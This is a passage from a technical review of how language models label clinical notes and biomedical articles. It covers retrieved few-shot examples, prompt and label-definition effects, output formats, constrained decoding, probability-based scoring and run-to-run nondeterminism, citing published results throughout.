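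### Medical terms and relations

Ge and colleagues compared similar examples with random ones in more detail, though on a different task and with bigger models. The models had to find every medical term in a text and give its type, and a term counted as correct only if both its exact words and its type were right. They tested GPT-4, which is closed, and two open-weight models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Of the five datasets, one (MIMIC-III) consists of clinical notes, three come from research articles, and one comes from Reddit posts about the effects of opioid use.

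The team compared TF-IDF with three neural search methods. SBERT makes one embedding per text. DPR also makes one embedding per text, but uses separate networks for the stored texts and the new one. ColBERT compares texts token by token. The table shows each method's gain in F1 points over random examples, averaged over the models and datasets. The score for random examples is an average over four draws.

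| Examples in the prompt | TF-IDF | SBERT | DPR | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

All four methods beat random selection at every prompt length, and their advantage was largest in the shortest prompts. Ge and colleagues expected this, since a larger random draw is more likely to include a useful example. A hospital with room for only five examples therefore gains the most from searching for them.

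The differences between search methods are harder to interpret. On the clinical notes, TF-IDF had the best average over the three models with five examples (72.2), ColBERT with ten (73.9) and SBERT with twenty (70.3). Some of the small gaps between methods may be noise, because Llama 3 ran at a temperature of 0.5 and GPT-OSS at 1.0, so both drew their tokens partly at random.

Ge and colleagues also measured the effect of a larger store, using Llama 3 and averaging over TF-IDF and SBERT. With five examples per prompt, increasing the store from 50 to 200 texts raised F1 from 68.8 to 71.5 on the clinical notes and from 75.1 to 78.5 on articles about chemicals and diseases. On the clinical notes, searching the whole training set scored lower than searching 200 texts, possibly because a larger store contains more texts that are similar to the input but unhelpful as examples.

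Zhan and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They picked examples in four ways: at random, by similarity, by similarity with some variety, and by category, so that the different labels were represented. The four tasks were finding names of genes and proteins, identifying two kinds of relation between medical concepts, and classifying health advice. None of the texts were patient notes. Zhan and colleagues single out drug interactions, where similar examples, with or without variety, did significantly better than random ones. The best F1 on that task was 0.97, a 26.4% improvement. Random selection therefore scored about 0.70 if that figure means percentage points, or about 0.76 if it is a relative gain. The models had already been trained on the task, which makes it harder to tell how much prompting alone would gain.

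### Better rankings without better labels

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested models closer to the size a hospital would run: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, along with one large model, Llama 3.1 70B. All four were compressed to about four bits per parameter. The models read abstracts of research articles, not clinical notes, and had to predict which articles experts had kept for reviews of 15 drug classes. Each class had between 284 and 2,745 abstracts, of which the experts had kept between 2% and 35%, a range similar to that of rare and common complications in a registry.

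Proboszcz and Cichosz took the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token, scaled them to add up to 1, and ranked the abstracts by the probability of "yes" instead of using the model's answer directly. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each point down the list. The area is 1 when every article the experts kept ranks above every article they rejected. A random order gives an area about equal to the share of kept articles, which averages 0.19 over the 15 topics.

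| Prompt | Area, averaged over 15 topics and four models |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.363 |
| Three random examples | 0.357 |
| Three similar examples (three embedding models) | 0.468 to 0.476 |
| Three similar examples, always two rejected articles and one kept | 0.384 |

Random examples had no effect here, but Kurt Miller's team found that they helped small models label sections. The number of labels may explain the difference. When a model has to choose among many section types, it can learn from almost any example what the labels look like and how the team uses them. It has little of this to learn when the answer is only yes or no.

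The first similar example helped most, raising the area from 0.363 to 0.428. The next two raised it to 0.468, and a fourth added nothing. Similar examples improved the ranking on all 15 topics, with gains from 0.06 (antihistamines) to 0.18 (opioids) for the best embedding model. Neither the number of labelled abstracts nor the zero-shot score predicts which topics gained most. For example, statins, with 2,745 abstracts, gained 0.07, while anti-inflammatory painkillers, with 358, gained 0.16.

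The prompts with a fixed mix of labels kept only about a quarter of the gain. Their examples also came from a search, but the mix was the same for every abstract, so it gave no hint about the answer. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the neighbours' labels. If the experts had kept all three similar articles, they had probably kept the new one too. A fixed mix also forces the software to pass over closer examples for more distant ones, which may explain part of the loss. Balancing the labels did help in the food-recall tests by Randl and colleagues, but those tests had 22 labels rather than two.

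The better ranking did not lead to better decisions. Proboszcz and Cichosz also turned each probability into a yes or a no, with a cut-off at 0.5, and scored the result by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect yes answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect no answers. The coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for decisions no better than chance. It was 0.171 without examples and 0.163 with three similar examples.

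An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose experts keep two of ten abstracts, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 to those two, between 0.55 and 0.85 to six others, and below 0.5 to the last two. The model ranks both kept abstracts above all the others, so the area is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts eight abstracts, six of them wrongly, and the coefficient is (2 × 2 − 6 × 0) / √(8 × 2 × 8 × 2), or 0.25. Raising the cut-off to 0.87 would bring the coefficient to 1.

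The same thing can happen to a hospital that asks a model whether a complication is present and takes its answer. With two labels of one token each, greedy decoding is the same as a cut-off at 0.5 on the relative probability of the two labels. To benefit from the better ranking, the hospital would have to read the probabilities and choose the cut-off on its own labelled notes.

Older methods did as well as the language models with the same labelled abstracts. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, reached an area of 0.5, as did two BERT-type models that Proboszcz and Cichosz trained on the task. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.5 with default settings and 0.55 after tuning. The language models came close to 0.5 at best and needed far more computing power.

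In every test, the search could choose from four-fifths of a topic's labelled abstracts, and it used about 80% of these as examples for at least one test abstract. Proboszcz and Cichosz expect that a smaller store would have given worse results. The medical-term results of Ge and colleagues suggest otherwise, since 100 to 200 texts were enough there, but Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters could rely more on what it already knew about diseases and chemicals.

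### Symptoms in rare-disease texts

Similar examples can also fail to help at all. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, Xi, Deng and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4o, a closed model, to find four kinds of term in articles from a reference database on rare diseases, not in patient notes. The terms were rare diseases, other diseases, signs (which someone else can observe) and symptoms (which only the patient feels). Xi and colleagues tested the model on about 208 of the 1,041 articles and drew the examples from the 70% reserved for training. Each prompt included between one and 16 examples, chosen at random, by similarity to the text, or by similarity to a cluster of texts that then shared the same examples. For comparison, they also trained a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on the training texts.

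| Kind of term | Mentions in all 1,041 texts | F1, no examples | F1, best with similar examples | F1, trained GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 5,221 | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 |
| Other diseases | 2,348 | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 |
| Signs | 5,333 | 0.392 | about 0.50 | 0.541 |
| Symptoms | 396 | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.614 |

The column for similar examples shows only the best of many settings, so it makes them look more helpful than they typically were. Even so, no setting beat the zero-shot prompt on symptoms, and in some settings the examples lowered the score. The labelled texts contained enough information for better results, since the trained model reached 0.614 and, in an earlier study, a BERT-type model trained on medical text reached 0.648.

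Of the symptoms that GPT-4o listed, 46% matched nothing that the experts had marked. Many were words such as "fatigue" and "nausea", which the experts had left out even though they are symptoms by the definition in the prompt. Giving the model up to 16 examples did not teach it whatever rule the experts followed. Symptoms were also scarce, with only 396 mentions in the whole collection, so at least 330 of the roughly 730 training texts contain none. An example drawn from one of those texts had an empty answer, so it did not show the model which words count as symptoms.

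Xi and colleagues also retrieved disease definitions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and put one or two of them in the prompt. This improved 13 of 48 precision, recall and F1 scores, usually by a small margin. They suggest that GPT-4o had already learned most of what the definitions contained. A lightweight model may have learned less and so benefit more from them, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect that retrieved reference text can replace labelled examples.

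Adding four examples raised the cost of finding rare diseases in one text from 0.19 to 0.64 cents at OpenAI's April 2025 rates, and raised F1 from 0.702 to 0.760. Going beyond four examples brought very little further improvement. A hospital that runs its own model pays no such fee, but the longer prompt takes more processing time.

### What decides the gain

In these studies, the size of the model's task matters less than what the model has to learn from the examples. Retrieving similar texts helps when the labels depend on a local habit that those texts show. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* is an extreme case. Models including GPT-4o wrote the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report, for 599 scans of the lung arteries, with examples from a bank of 11,399 earlier reports. Similar reports beat both fixed examples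 and no examples at every setting. The scores measured how closely the text resembled the radiologist's own, and a similar past report is a good guide to how radiologists at that hospital phrase things. However, the task was writing rather than labelling, and the bank may have made it too easy. The 11,998 reports, including those for the 599 scans, came from 10,681 patients, so the search could have fetched an earlier report on the same person for some scans.

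Everyday categories are another favourable case, even for a small model. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters sorted emergency patients' chief complaints, the reasons they gave for coming. With ten examples it was right 88.2% of the time, against 63% for BlueBERT, a BERT-type model for medical text. The labels probably explain why language models did better here than in article screening, where they only matched naive Bayes. Complaints such as chest pain or anxiety appear throughout a model's training data, but the experts who screened the articles rejected many for reasons like the wrong study design or the wrong patients, and three examples can't show all of those reasons. The test on complaints varied the number of examples and did not isolate the effect of similarity. Accuracy was 81.6% with five examples and 80.3% with twenty, so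 the best number was in the middle, as it was for the larger Llama 3 model on medical terms.

Similar examples are least promising where similar texts have different labels. Passages about smoking or living alone mostly belong to social history, so the examples most similar to such a passage will usually have the correct label. "Denies fever" and "reports fever" are also similar, but they have opposite labels when the task is to identify fever, so one is a misleading example for the other.

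A team can check whether similar passages tend to share a label before it runs any language model. For each passage in the store, the software finds the nearest other passage and checks whether the two labels match. The raw share of matches can be misleading, so the team should convert it into a kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. For chills in the Dutch primary care notes, two patients picked at random would have the same label about 91% of the time (0.951² + 0.046² + 0.003²), because few notes mention chills. A search whose nearest neighbours match 91% of the time on that task therefore does no better than chance, while the same figure on a task with ten equally common section types would give a kappa of 0.90.

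## How instructions, label definitions and output format change the labels

Retrieved examples differ from note to note, but the rest of the prompt stays the same, so a flaw in the fixed text can affect every label. The table lists the parts of such a prompt, one that asks whether a patient has a fever.

| Part of the prompt | Example | How it can change a label |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | "Does this patient have a fever?" | "Has this patient had a fever?" also covers a fever that has passed |
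| Label definitions | "Absent: the note says that there is no fever" | Without this, the model may answer "absent" when the note never mentions fever |
| Chat template | Markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins | With the wrong markers, the model may continue the note instead of answering |
| Output format | "Answer with one word" | A program may misread a longer answer |
| Request for reasoning | "Explain, then answer" | The model predicts the label from its own explanation as well as from the note |

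### Where "no" and "not documented" part

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tests how much the labels depend on the wording of the prompt. It uses three prompts for the same set of labels: a prose description of the task, an instruction to find the evidence for each answer first, and a questionnaire. With each prompt, the model marks 17 flags, such as acute kidney injury or living alone, as "yes", "no" or "not documented", and chooses the main reason for admission from a list of 47 tags.

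Murin ran all three prompts on the same 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston hospital records. The models were GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, both closed. The temperature was 0, so random token sampling does not explain the differences.

Murin compared pairs of prompts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. For the flags, the median kappa was 0.69 with the small model and 0.68 with the large one. On a larger set of 6,500 notes, which only the small model labelled, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and 1.9% between "yes" and "no".

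Murin then merged "no" and "not documented" into one label, without running the models again. Disagreements on the 6,500 notes fell from 24,523 to 7,688. On the 1,500 notes, the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Merging two labels can never add disagreements, but a drop this large shows that most of them were about whether the note ruled out a condition or didn't mention it, rather than about which patients had it.

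An invented discharge summary shows how this happens:

> Aged 81. Hip fracture after a fall at home, repaired next day. Confused and agitated on the second night, clear by day 4. Lives with her son. Discharged home.

One of the 17 flags is cognitive impairment, by which Murin means a lasting condition such as dementia. The confusion in this note looks like delirium, which is temporary, and the note doesn't mention dementia. Murin's three prompts have different rules for such a case:

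| Prompt | Rule | Label for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Delirium without underlying dementia counts as "no" | no |
| Evidence first | The same case counts as "no" or "not documented" | either |
| Questionnaire | "No" requires an explicit statement, and a clear mind at discharge is not enough | not documented |

"Not documented" is the safer label for dementia, since an 81-year-old who becomes confused after surgery may well have undocumented dementia. But a model that answers "no" to the first prompt is following its instructions. The flag for living alone doesn't have this problem, because "lives with her son" means "no" under all three prompts.

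The three prompts define "no" differently on this flag, so some of what Murin measured as an effect of wording is an effect of definitions. Before the main comparison, an automatic procedure also rewrote the questionnaire to bring its answers closer to those of the other two prompts, which cut one group of systematic disagreements from 547 to 75. Two hospitals that write their prompts independently may therefore agree less than Murin's prompts did.

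The distinction between "absent" and "not mentioned" matters most when "absent" is rare. In the Dutch primary care notes, chills were "absent" for 0.3% of patients and "not mentioned" for 95.1%. If a model found every true "absent" but also gave that label to 1% of the patients whose notes don't mention chills, it would produce about three wrong "absent" labels for every right one.

Murin's prose prompt tells the model to prefer "not documented" when uncertain, so the label covers both notes that lack the information and notes that the model could not interpret. The two cases can't be separated afterwards from the label alone. A fourth value, such as "unclear", would keep them apart.

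A team that only needs to know who had a condition can avoid most of this by using two labels, "yes" and "not yes". If the team also needs explicit denials, Murin suggests asking about them in a separate field. There is no direct evidence for either approach yet, since Murin merged the labels after labeling and did not test a prompt that asks for only two.

### Changing the wording and changing the model

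The two models had almost the same median kappa across the flags, but their kappas for some individual flags differed widely. The larger model's kappa was 0.42 higher for cognitive impairment and 0.40 lower for acute kidney injury. After Murin merged "no" and "not documented", the larger model's kappa for kidney injury was 0.06 higher than the smaller model's. The larger model was therefore more consistent in identifying who had kidney injury, but less consistent in distinguishing "no" from "not documented".

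The label for the main reason for admission depended more on the model than on the prompt's wording. When Murin kept the prompt and changed the model, the label changed on 46% to 48% of notes. A change of prompt altered the label on about 12% of notes with the larger model and on 26% to 32% with the smaller one.

Many of the changes involved vague tags. For instance, the list has one tag for heart valve disease and another for other heart problems, and the choice between such similar tags often depended on the prompt. Catch-all tags made up 44% of the tags the small model assigned and 26% of those the large model assigned. Clearly defined conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung, caused less confusion. Before changing the prompt, a team can reduce this disagreement by removing catch-all tags or stating when each one applies.

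The prompt's wording can also change how often a model assigns a label. With the questionnaire, the small model labeled 15.5% of admissions as the investigation of an unexplained symptom, compared with 5.1% with the evidence-first prompt. A researcher who used different prompts for two hospitals could mistake such a gap for a difference between their patients.

Murin had no expert labels for these notes, so the results show how stable the labels are but give little evidence of whether they are correct. The closest outside check is a comparison with billing codes. For acute kidney injury, each prompt's labels agreed with the codes at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.78, but the codes also miss cases.

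The numbers do not carry over to open models because they come from two closed models of one family, three prompts and one hospital's notes. The gap in the definitions does carry over. If a prompt doesn't specify how to label delirium in a patient with no recorded dementia, every model has to choose a label without guidance, and different models will choose differently. The small model's greater sensitivity on the admission tag is also a reason to expect trouble with lightweight open models, though Murin did not test any.

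### Task descriptions and definitions with open models

The largest effect of a prompt on an open model comes from Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*. They used Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 70 billion to find signs of intellectual disability in 314 summaries about people with severe mental illness. An expert had found such signs in 29 of the summaries.

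They tried two methods. In one, the model read the whole summary and answered yes or no. In the other, it first extracted the evidence for a disability, then classified only the extracted text. For both steps, they varied whether the prompt included a definition, examples, both or neither. The table shows the F1 for "disability" with Flan-T5. Each range covers the four versions of the classification prompt.

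| Prompt for the extraction step | F1 |
|---|---|
| No extraction, whole summary | 0.71–0.77 |
| Question only | 0.30–0.35 |
| Question and definition | 0.22–0.25 |
| Question and two examples | 0.60–0.68 |
| Question, definition and two examples | 0.77–0.86 |

When the model extracted information from the summary before classifying it, the gap between the best and worst extraction prompts was 0.5 to 0.6, even with the same classification prompt. When the model classified the whole summary directly, the wording of the prompt hardly mattered, and adding a definition did not help. The extraction step created most of the sensitivity to wording, because any mistake in it carried through to the label.

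Part of the failure came from the extraction question, which was worded to find out what evidence of intellectual disability the patient displayed and so presupposed that there was some. The definition also listed many possible signs, including premature birth, trouble at school and memory problems, and many people without a disability have at least one of them. In the worst setting, the pipeline flagged about 200 of the 314 patients, 25 of them correctly. One of the two examples in the better prompts had the answer "No evidence", which probably showed the model that it could give that answer. With the definition and both examples in each step, the pipeline flagged 22 patients, all correctly.

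Only 29 patients were positive, so each one moves recall by 3.4 points. The best prompt was also chosen from many tested on the same summaries, and the temperature of 0.7 added some randomness. Still, a gap of 0.5 is too large to be due to chance. A keyword search for "IQ" and "mental handicap" had an F1 of 0.845, better than all but one of the automatic settings. Flan-T5 and Llama 2 are both old models now. Llama 2 never scored above 0.45 without human help, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 did better because it was trained on instructions.

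In a more recent comparison, Asperger and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 entries from the stroke registry, using a prompt with the full tree of 89 categories. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, had an F1 of 87.2%, and MedGemma, a medical model of the same size, had 64.4%. The team then wrote a second prompt with rules for what to infer from an entry, a dictionary of the registry's abbreviations, and guidance on the levels of the tree. With this prompt, the F1 of Qwen 3.5 rose to 91.0%. They did not test MedGemma with the second prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed its gap with Qwen 3.5.

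Most of the improvement came from recall, which rose by 8.7 points for Qwen 3.5. For GPT-5.4, the team also reports precision, which fell from 95.3% to 91.9% while recall rose from 83.3% to 92.9%. With 1,787 reference labels, that means roughly 170 more correct labels and 70 more wrong ones. Rules about what a model may infer will usually raise recall and lower precision, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the registry is used. The extra errors are easier to tolerate if someone reviews every flagged complication by hand than if the counts are published without review.

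The rise to 91.0% probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the team used the same 1,000 entries to improve the prompt and to measure the result. The doctor who wrote the reference labels had also seen another GPT model's suggestions. On 300 new entries, Qwen 3.5 with the second prompt scored 90.5% (confidence interval 87.5% to 93.5%). The team didn't test the first prompt on these entries, so this result confirms the second prompt's accuracy but not its gain over the first.

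A wider comparison suggests that the effect of the prompt depends on the task. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 open models on pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The models had to fill in fields such as tumour type, grade or the severity of brain shrinkage. The team, led from the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam, compared six prompting strategies:

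- instructions only (zero-shot)
- one random example
- three random examples
- three examples with written-out reasoning, and a request to think step by step
- the same, with a vote over several answers
- a "prompt graph", which splits the task into small questions whose order depends on earlier answers.

For a tumour report, a prompt graph might first have the model check whether the report describes a tumour, and ask for the grade only if the model finds one. The graph's designer therefore decides in advance which labels can occur together. Prompt graphs had the largest average gain over zero-shot prompting (12.7%), followed by step-by-step reasoning (8.2%), one example (6.5%), voting (6.1%) and three examples (5.1%). (The paper's abstract reports a 13% gain for three examples, but the detailed results do not support that figure.) Prompt graphs were also the best strategy most often, in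 37 of the 105 combinations of model and task, compared with six for zero-shot prompting.

The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. The choice of prompting strategy explained 0.2% to 35% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, and the choice of model explained 18% to 37%. Good prompts did not make up for a very small model. With the best strategy for each model, three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters averaged 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for general models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and 0.78 for models of more than 150 billion.

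The three medical models averaged 0.73, although they had 27 to 70 billion parameters. This fits MedGemma's low score in the stroke registry and a 2024 study in which Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave seven models instructions collected from doctors. Scores in that study varied substantially with the phrasing, and models trained on clinical text were especially sensitive to it.

### Chat templates and layout

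Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout called the chat template, and each family of models has its own. Special markers, each a single token in the model's vocabulary, show where the general instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Software normally adds these markers, so the person writing the prompt may never see them.

If the chat template is missing or wrong, the prompt no longer looks like the conversations in the training data, and the model may continue the clinical note, answer its own question several times, or give a different label. Within a template, the label definitions can go in the system message or the user's message, and the examples can go in one long message or appear as earlier questions with their answers. These versions contain the same words, but the token sequence differs in each.

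Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, tested whether Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters could tell people with Parkinson disease from healthy people. They converted ten measurements per person, such as movement scores and brain scan results, into text and compared four layouts: plain sentences, a table, text with special markers, and a table with special markers.

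Shin and colleagues report that the markers substantially changed both the accuracy of the Llama models and the stability of their answers. Both models did best with a layout that included the markers, and each got only one of 122 people wrong. For each model, the published tables list only the best of 16 combinations of layout and number of examples, which the team chose using the same 122 people. The results show that a good layout can work very well, but not how much worse a poor one does. The input was also ten tidy measurements, which are easier to label than a clinical note.

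The layout of the requested output can matter as much. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, asked open models to find two pressure ratios, FFR and iFR, in 1,342 Portuguese reports on heart arteries. Doctors use these ratios to judge whether a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The task was to copy numbers rather than choose labels, but the output format was one that labelling projects also use. It was JSON, a standard way of writing named fields that a program can read. The team tried two templates for the same ten fields, shown here in English for one artery:

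```
Flat:    {"Circumflex_FFR": null, "Circumflex_iFR": null}

Nested:  {"Circumflex": {"FFR": null, "iFR": null}}
```

Without examples in the prompt, these were the F1 scores for detecting whether a report gave a value:

| Model | Flat template | Nested template |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.874 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.878 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.877 | 0.881 |

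The smaller models lost accuracy from a change that no clinician would consider meaningful, while GPT-OSS was unaffected. The scores do not show whether Mistral misread the nested template or the team's program had trouble with Mistral's output. In the results table, some rows for prompts with examples are identical to the last digit for different models, which suggests a copying error. The zero-shot rows above are not among them, but small differences in this study are still weak evidence.

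### Asking for reasons

If the prompt asks for reasoning before the label, the model predicts the label partly from that reasoning. For the note about the hip fracture, first writing "the confusion cleared by day 4, and the note does not mention dementia" makes "not documented" more likely, while first writing "the patient recovered fully" makes "no" more likely. The reasoning can therefore correct a label the model would otherwise get wrong, or lead it to a wrong one.

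An explanation written after the label cannot change it, but asking for one can, because the request is part of the prompt. Shin and colleagues tested this by asking for a diagnosis followed by three sentences of explanation. Among the 122 people, errors rose from one to two for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from one to three for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and stayed the same for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differences are too small to show a harm. The explanation may still help a reviewer, but it justifies a label already given and is not evidence of how the model reached it.

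The same holds inside a JSON template. If the label field comes before the field for the supporting quotation, the model chooses the label first and then selects a quotation to match it. Swapping the two fields makes the quotation part of the basis for the label.

When a model reasons before giving a label, each note takes longer, the model has more text in which to make mistakes, and the label is harder to find in the output. In the comparison by Spaanderman and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did better than zero-shot prompting on average but was the best strategy in only 10 of 105 combinations.

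### From the model's text to a label

A program has to convert the model's text into one of the allowed labels. This step, called parsing, can produce a wrong label from a correct answer. If the model answers "There is no sign that fever is present," a program that searches for "present" will record a fever. A program that searches for "no" will also match "not mentioned". Matching the whole answer against the list of labels avoids both errors, but it rejects "Absent." when the label is "absent", unless the program ignores capitalization and punctuation.

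JSON makes the fields easier to find but does not standardize their contents. Prathaban, Spaanderman and colleagues point out in *Structured Clinical Data Extraction with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a poster from the same group at Erasmus MC, that models may encode the same item as plain text, a list or nested fields. A reader would understand "absent", a list containing only "absent", and a "status" field with the value "absent" to mean the same thing, but a program needs a rule for each.

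Some answers will fit none of the labels, and how the team treats them affects the reported accuracy. If 10 of 100 answers are invalid and 81 of the other 90 are right, accuracy is 90% when the team leaves out the invalid ones and 81% when it counts them as errors. Murin left out invalid answers, as did Morgado and colleagues. This makes little difference when there are few, but it can hide a model's failures on difficult notes. The worst rule is to turn invalid answers into "not mentioned". For a symptom like chills, that label is nearly always right, so the failures would barely lower accuracy and would be easy to miss. Running the same prompt again at temperature 0 rarely helps, since the model will usually give the same invalid answer.

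Checks on the content can also remove correct answers. To catch invented values, Morgado and colleagues discarded any number that did not appear in the report exactly as the model had written it. The check discarded some correct values too, because the model had fixed typing errors in the reports, such as changing ",93" to 0.93. A labelling program that requires an exact quotation from the note will have the same problem whenever the model corrects a misspelling.

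#### Constrained decoding

Software can prevent invalid answers by restricting what the model may write. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid answer to zero and rescales the rest. If *V* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of token *i* in *V* is

*q*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j∈V</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>

where *p* are the model's original probabilities. This is constrained decoding. Asperger and colleagues used it to make sure that every answer was one of their 89 categories.

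Constrained decoding guarantees that a label is valid, but not that it is correct. In tests by Morgado and colleagues, a medical model called MedLlama produced no valid answers for 1,342 reports. With constrained decoding, all its answers were valid, but without examples in the prompt it found only about one in a thousand of the measurements. The other models became less accurate, with zero-shot F1 falling from 0.874 to 0.591 for Mistral, from 0.878 to 0.816 for Llama 3, and from 0.877 to 0.723 for GPT-OSS. The team also had to rearrange the prompt for these runs, so the constraint may not be the only cause. Qwen 3.5's good results in the stroke registry show that a model can still be accurate with constrained decoding.

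Restricting output to the allowed labels can reduce accuracy partly by forcing a label when the model would otherwise have written something else. Suppose the model is most likely to begin with "The patient" and gives the allowed labels probabilities of only 0.02 for "present", 0.01 for "absent" and 0.005 for "not mentioned". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so the software outputs "present" even though 96.5% of the original probability was on other text. A common remedy is to let the model write freely first and constrain only the final label.

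Another problem arises when labels share their first words. Take three section labels, and pretend that each word is one token:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| social history | 0.40 |
| past medical history | 0.35 |
| past surgical history | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable label when other labels share a first token. In one example, "social history" is the most probable label, but the two labels that begin with "past" have a combined probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding therefore chooses "past", continues with "medical" and outputs the second most probable label. The same can happen with a tree of categories if each label starts with the name of its branch. Short codes that share no tokens, such as A, B and C, avoid the problem, provided that the prompt explains them well.

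#### Scores from token probabilities

With an open model, the team can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities directly. The software puts each label in turn at the end of the prompt and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

P(label) = *p*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*t*<sub>2</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *p*(*t*<sub>m</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>m−1</sub>)

It then picks the label with the highest product, or divides each product by the sum of all the products to get scores that add up to 1. In the example with the three sections, this method picks "social history". The answer is always a valid label, and there is nothing to parse. This method penalises long label names, so the team should choose names of similar length or correct for the difference.

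Capitalization can also change the label. "No" and "no" are different tokens, and the model divides its probability between them. If "yes" has probability 0.40, "no" 0.30 and "No" 0.25, greedy decoding outputs "yes", but adding the probabilities of the two spellings gives 0.55 for "no". Two teams using the same model, note and prompt could therefore record opposite labels if only one of them adds the two probabilities.

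A team can use the scores to move the cut-off, which it would have to do to benefit from the better rankings that Proboszcz and Cichosz found. A hospital could also send notes with close scores to a person. But a label with a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right 90% of the time, and a team can only learn how often it is right by comparing the model's labels with expert labels. Scores are also less informative when the model reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the label before the model writes it. The score is then close to 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

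## Why the same note can get different labels, and how to measure it

A program may give the same note different labels on two runs. This is a repeatability problem if the set-up was identical both times, and a reproducibility problem if the prompt, software, hardware or model changed in between. The two are easy to confuse because the set-up can change unnoticed, for example when the server is busier on the second run or a colleague has added passages to the example store.

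### Random draws

At any temperature above zero, random sampling alone can change a label. In the earlier example, where the three labels have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, two runs give the same label with probability 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or 0.51. This rises to 0.77 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.93 at 0.3. Labels for clear notes change much less often. When the model gives one label a probability of 0.99, two runs agree about 98% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

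A team can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the same seed gives the same tokens only while the model, prompt, decoding settings and arithmetic also stay the same. Greedy decoding needs no seed, so it is simpler for choosing from a fixed list of labels.

### Rounding that depends on the other notes

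Greedy decoding sometimes gives the same note different labels, although in principle it should always give the same one. Computers store each number in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 twice gives 1230, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240.

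*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at temperature zero to batching. A common explanation is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at that moment. The label for a note can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between the notes in a batch.

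Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They diverged further later in the text.

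The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On one processor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials with the 8-billion-parameter model, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the new mode always gave the same one. The new mode was 34% slower on average with two versions of the attention code and 48% slower with a third. If it ran 34% slower, a six-hour overnight labelling job would take about eight hours, which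 many hospitals could accept.

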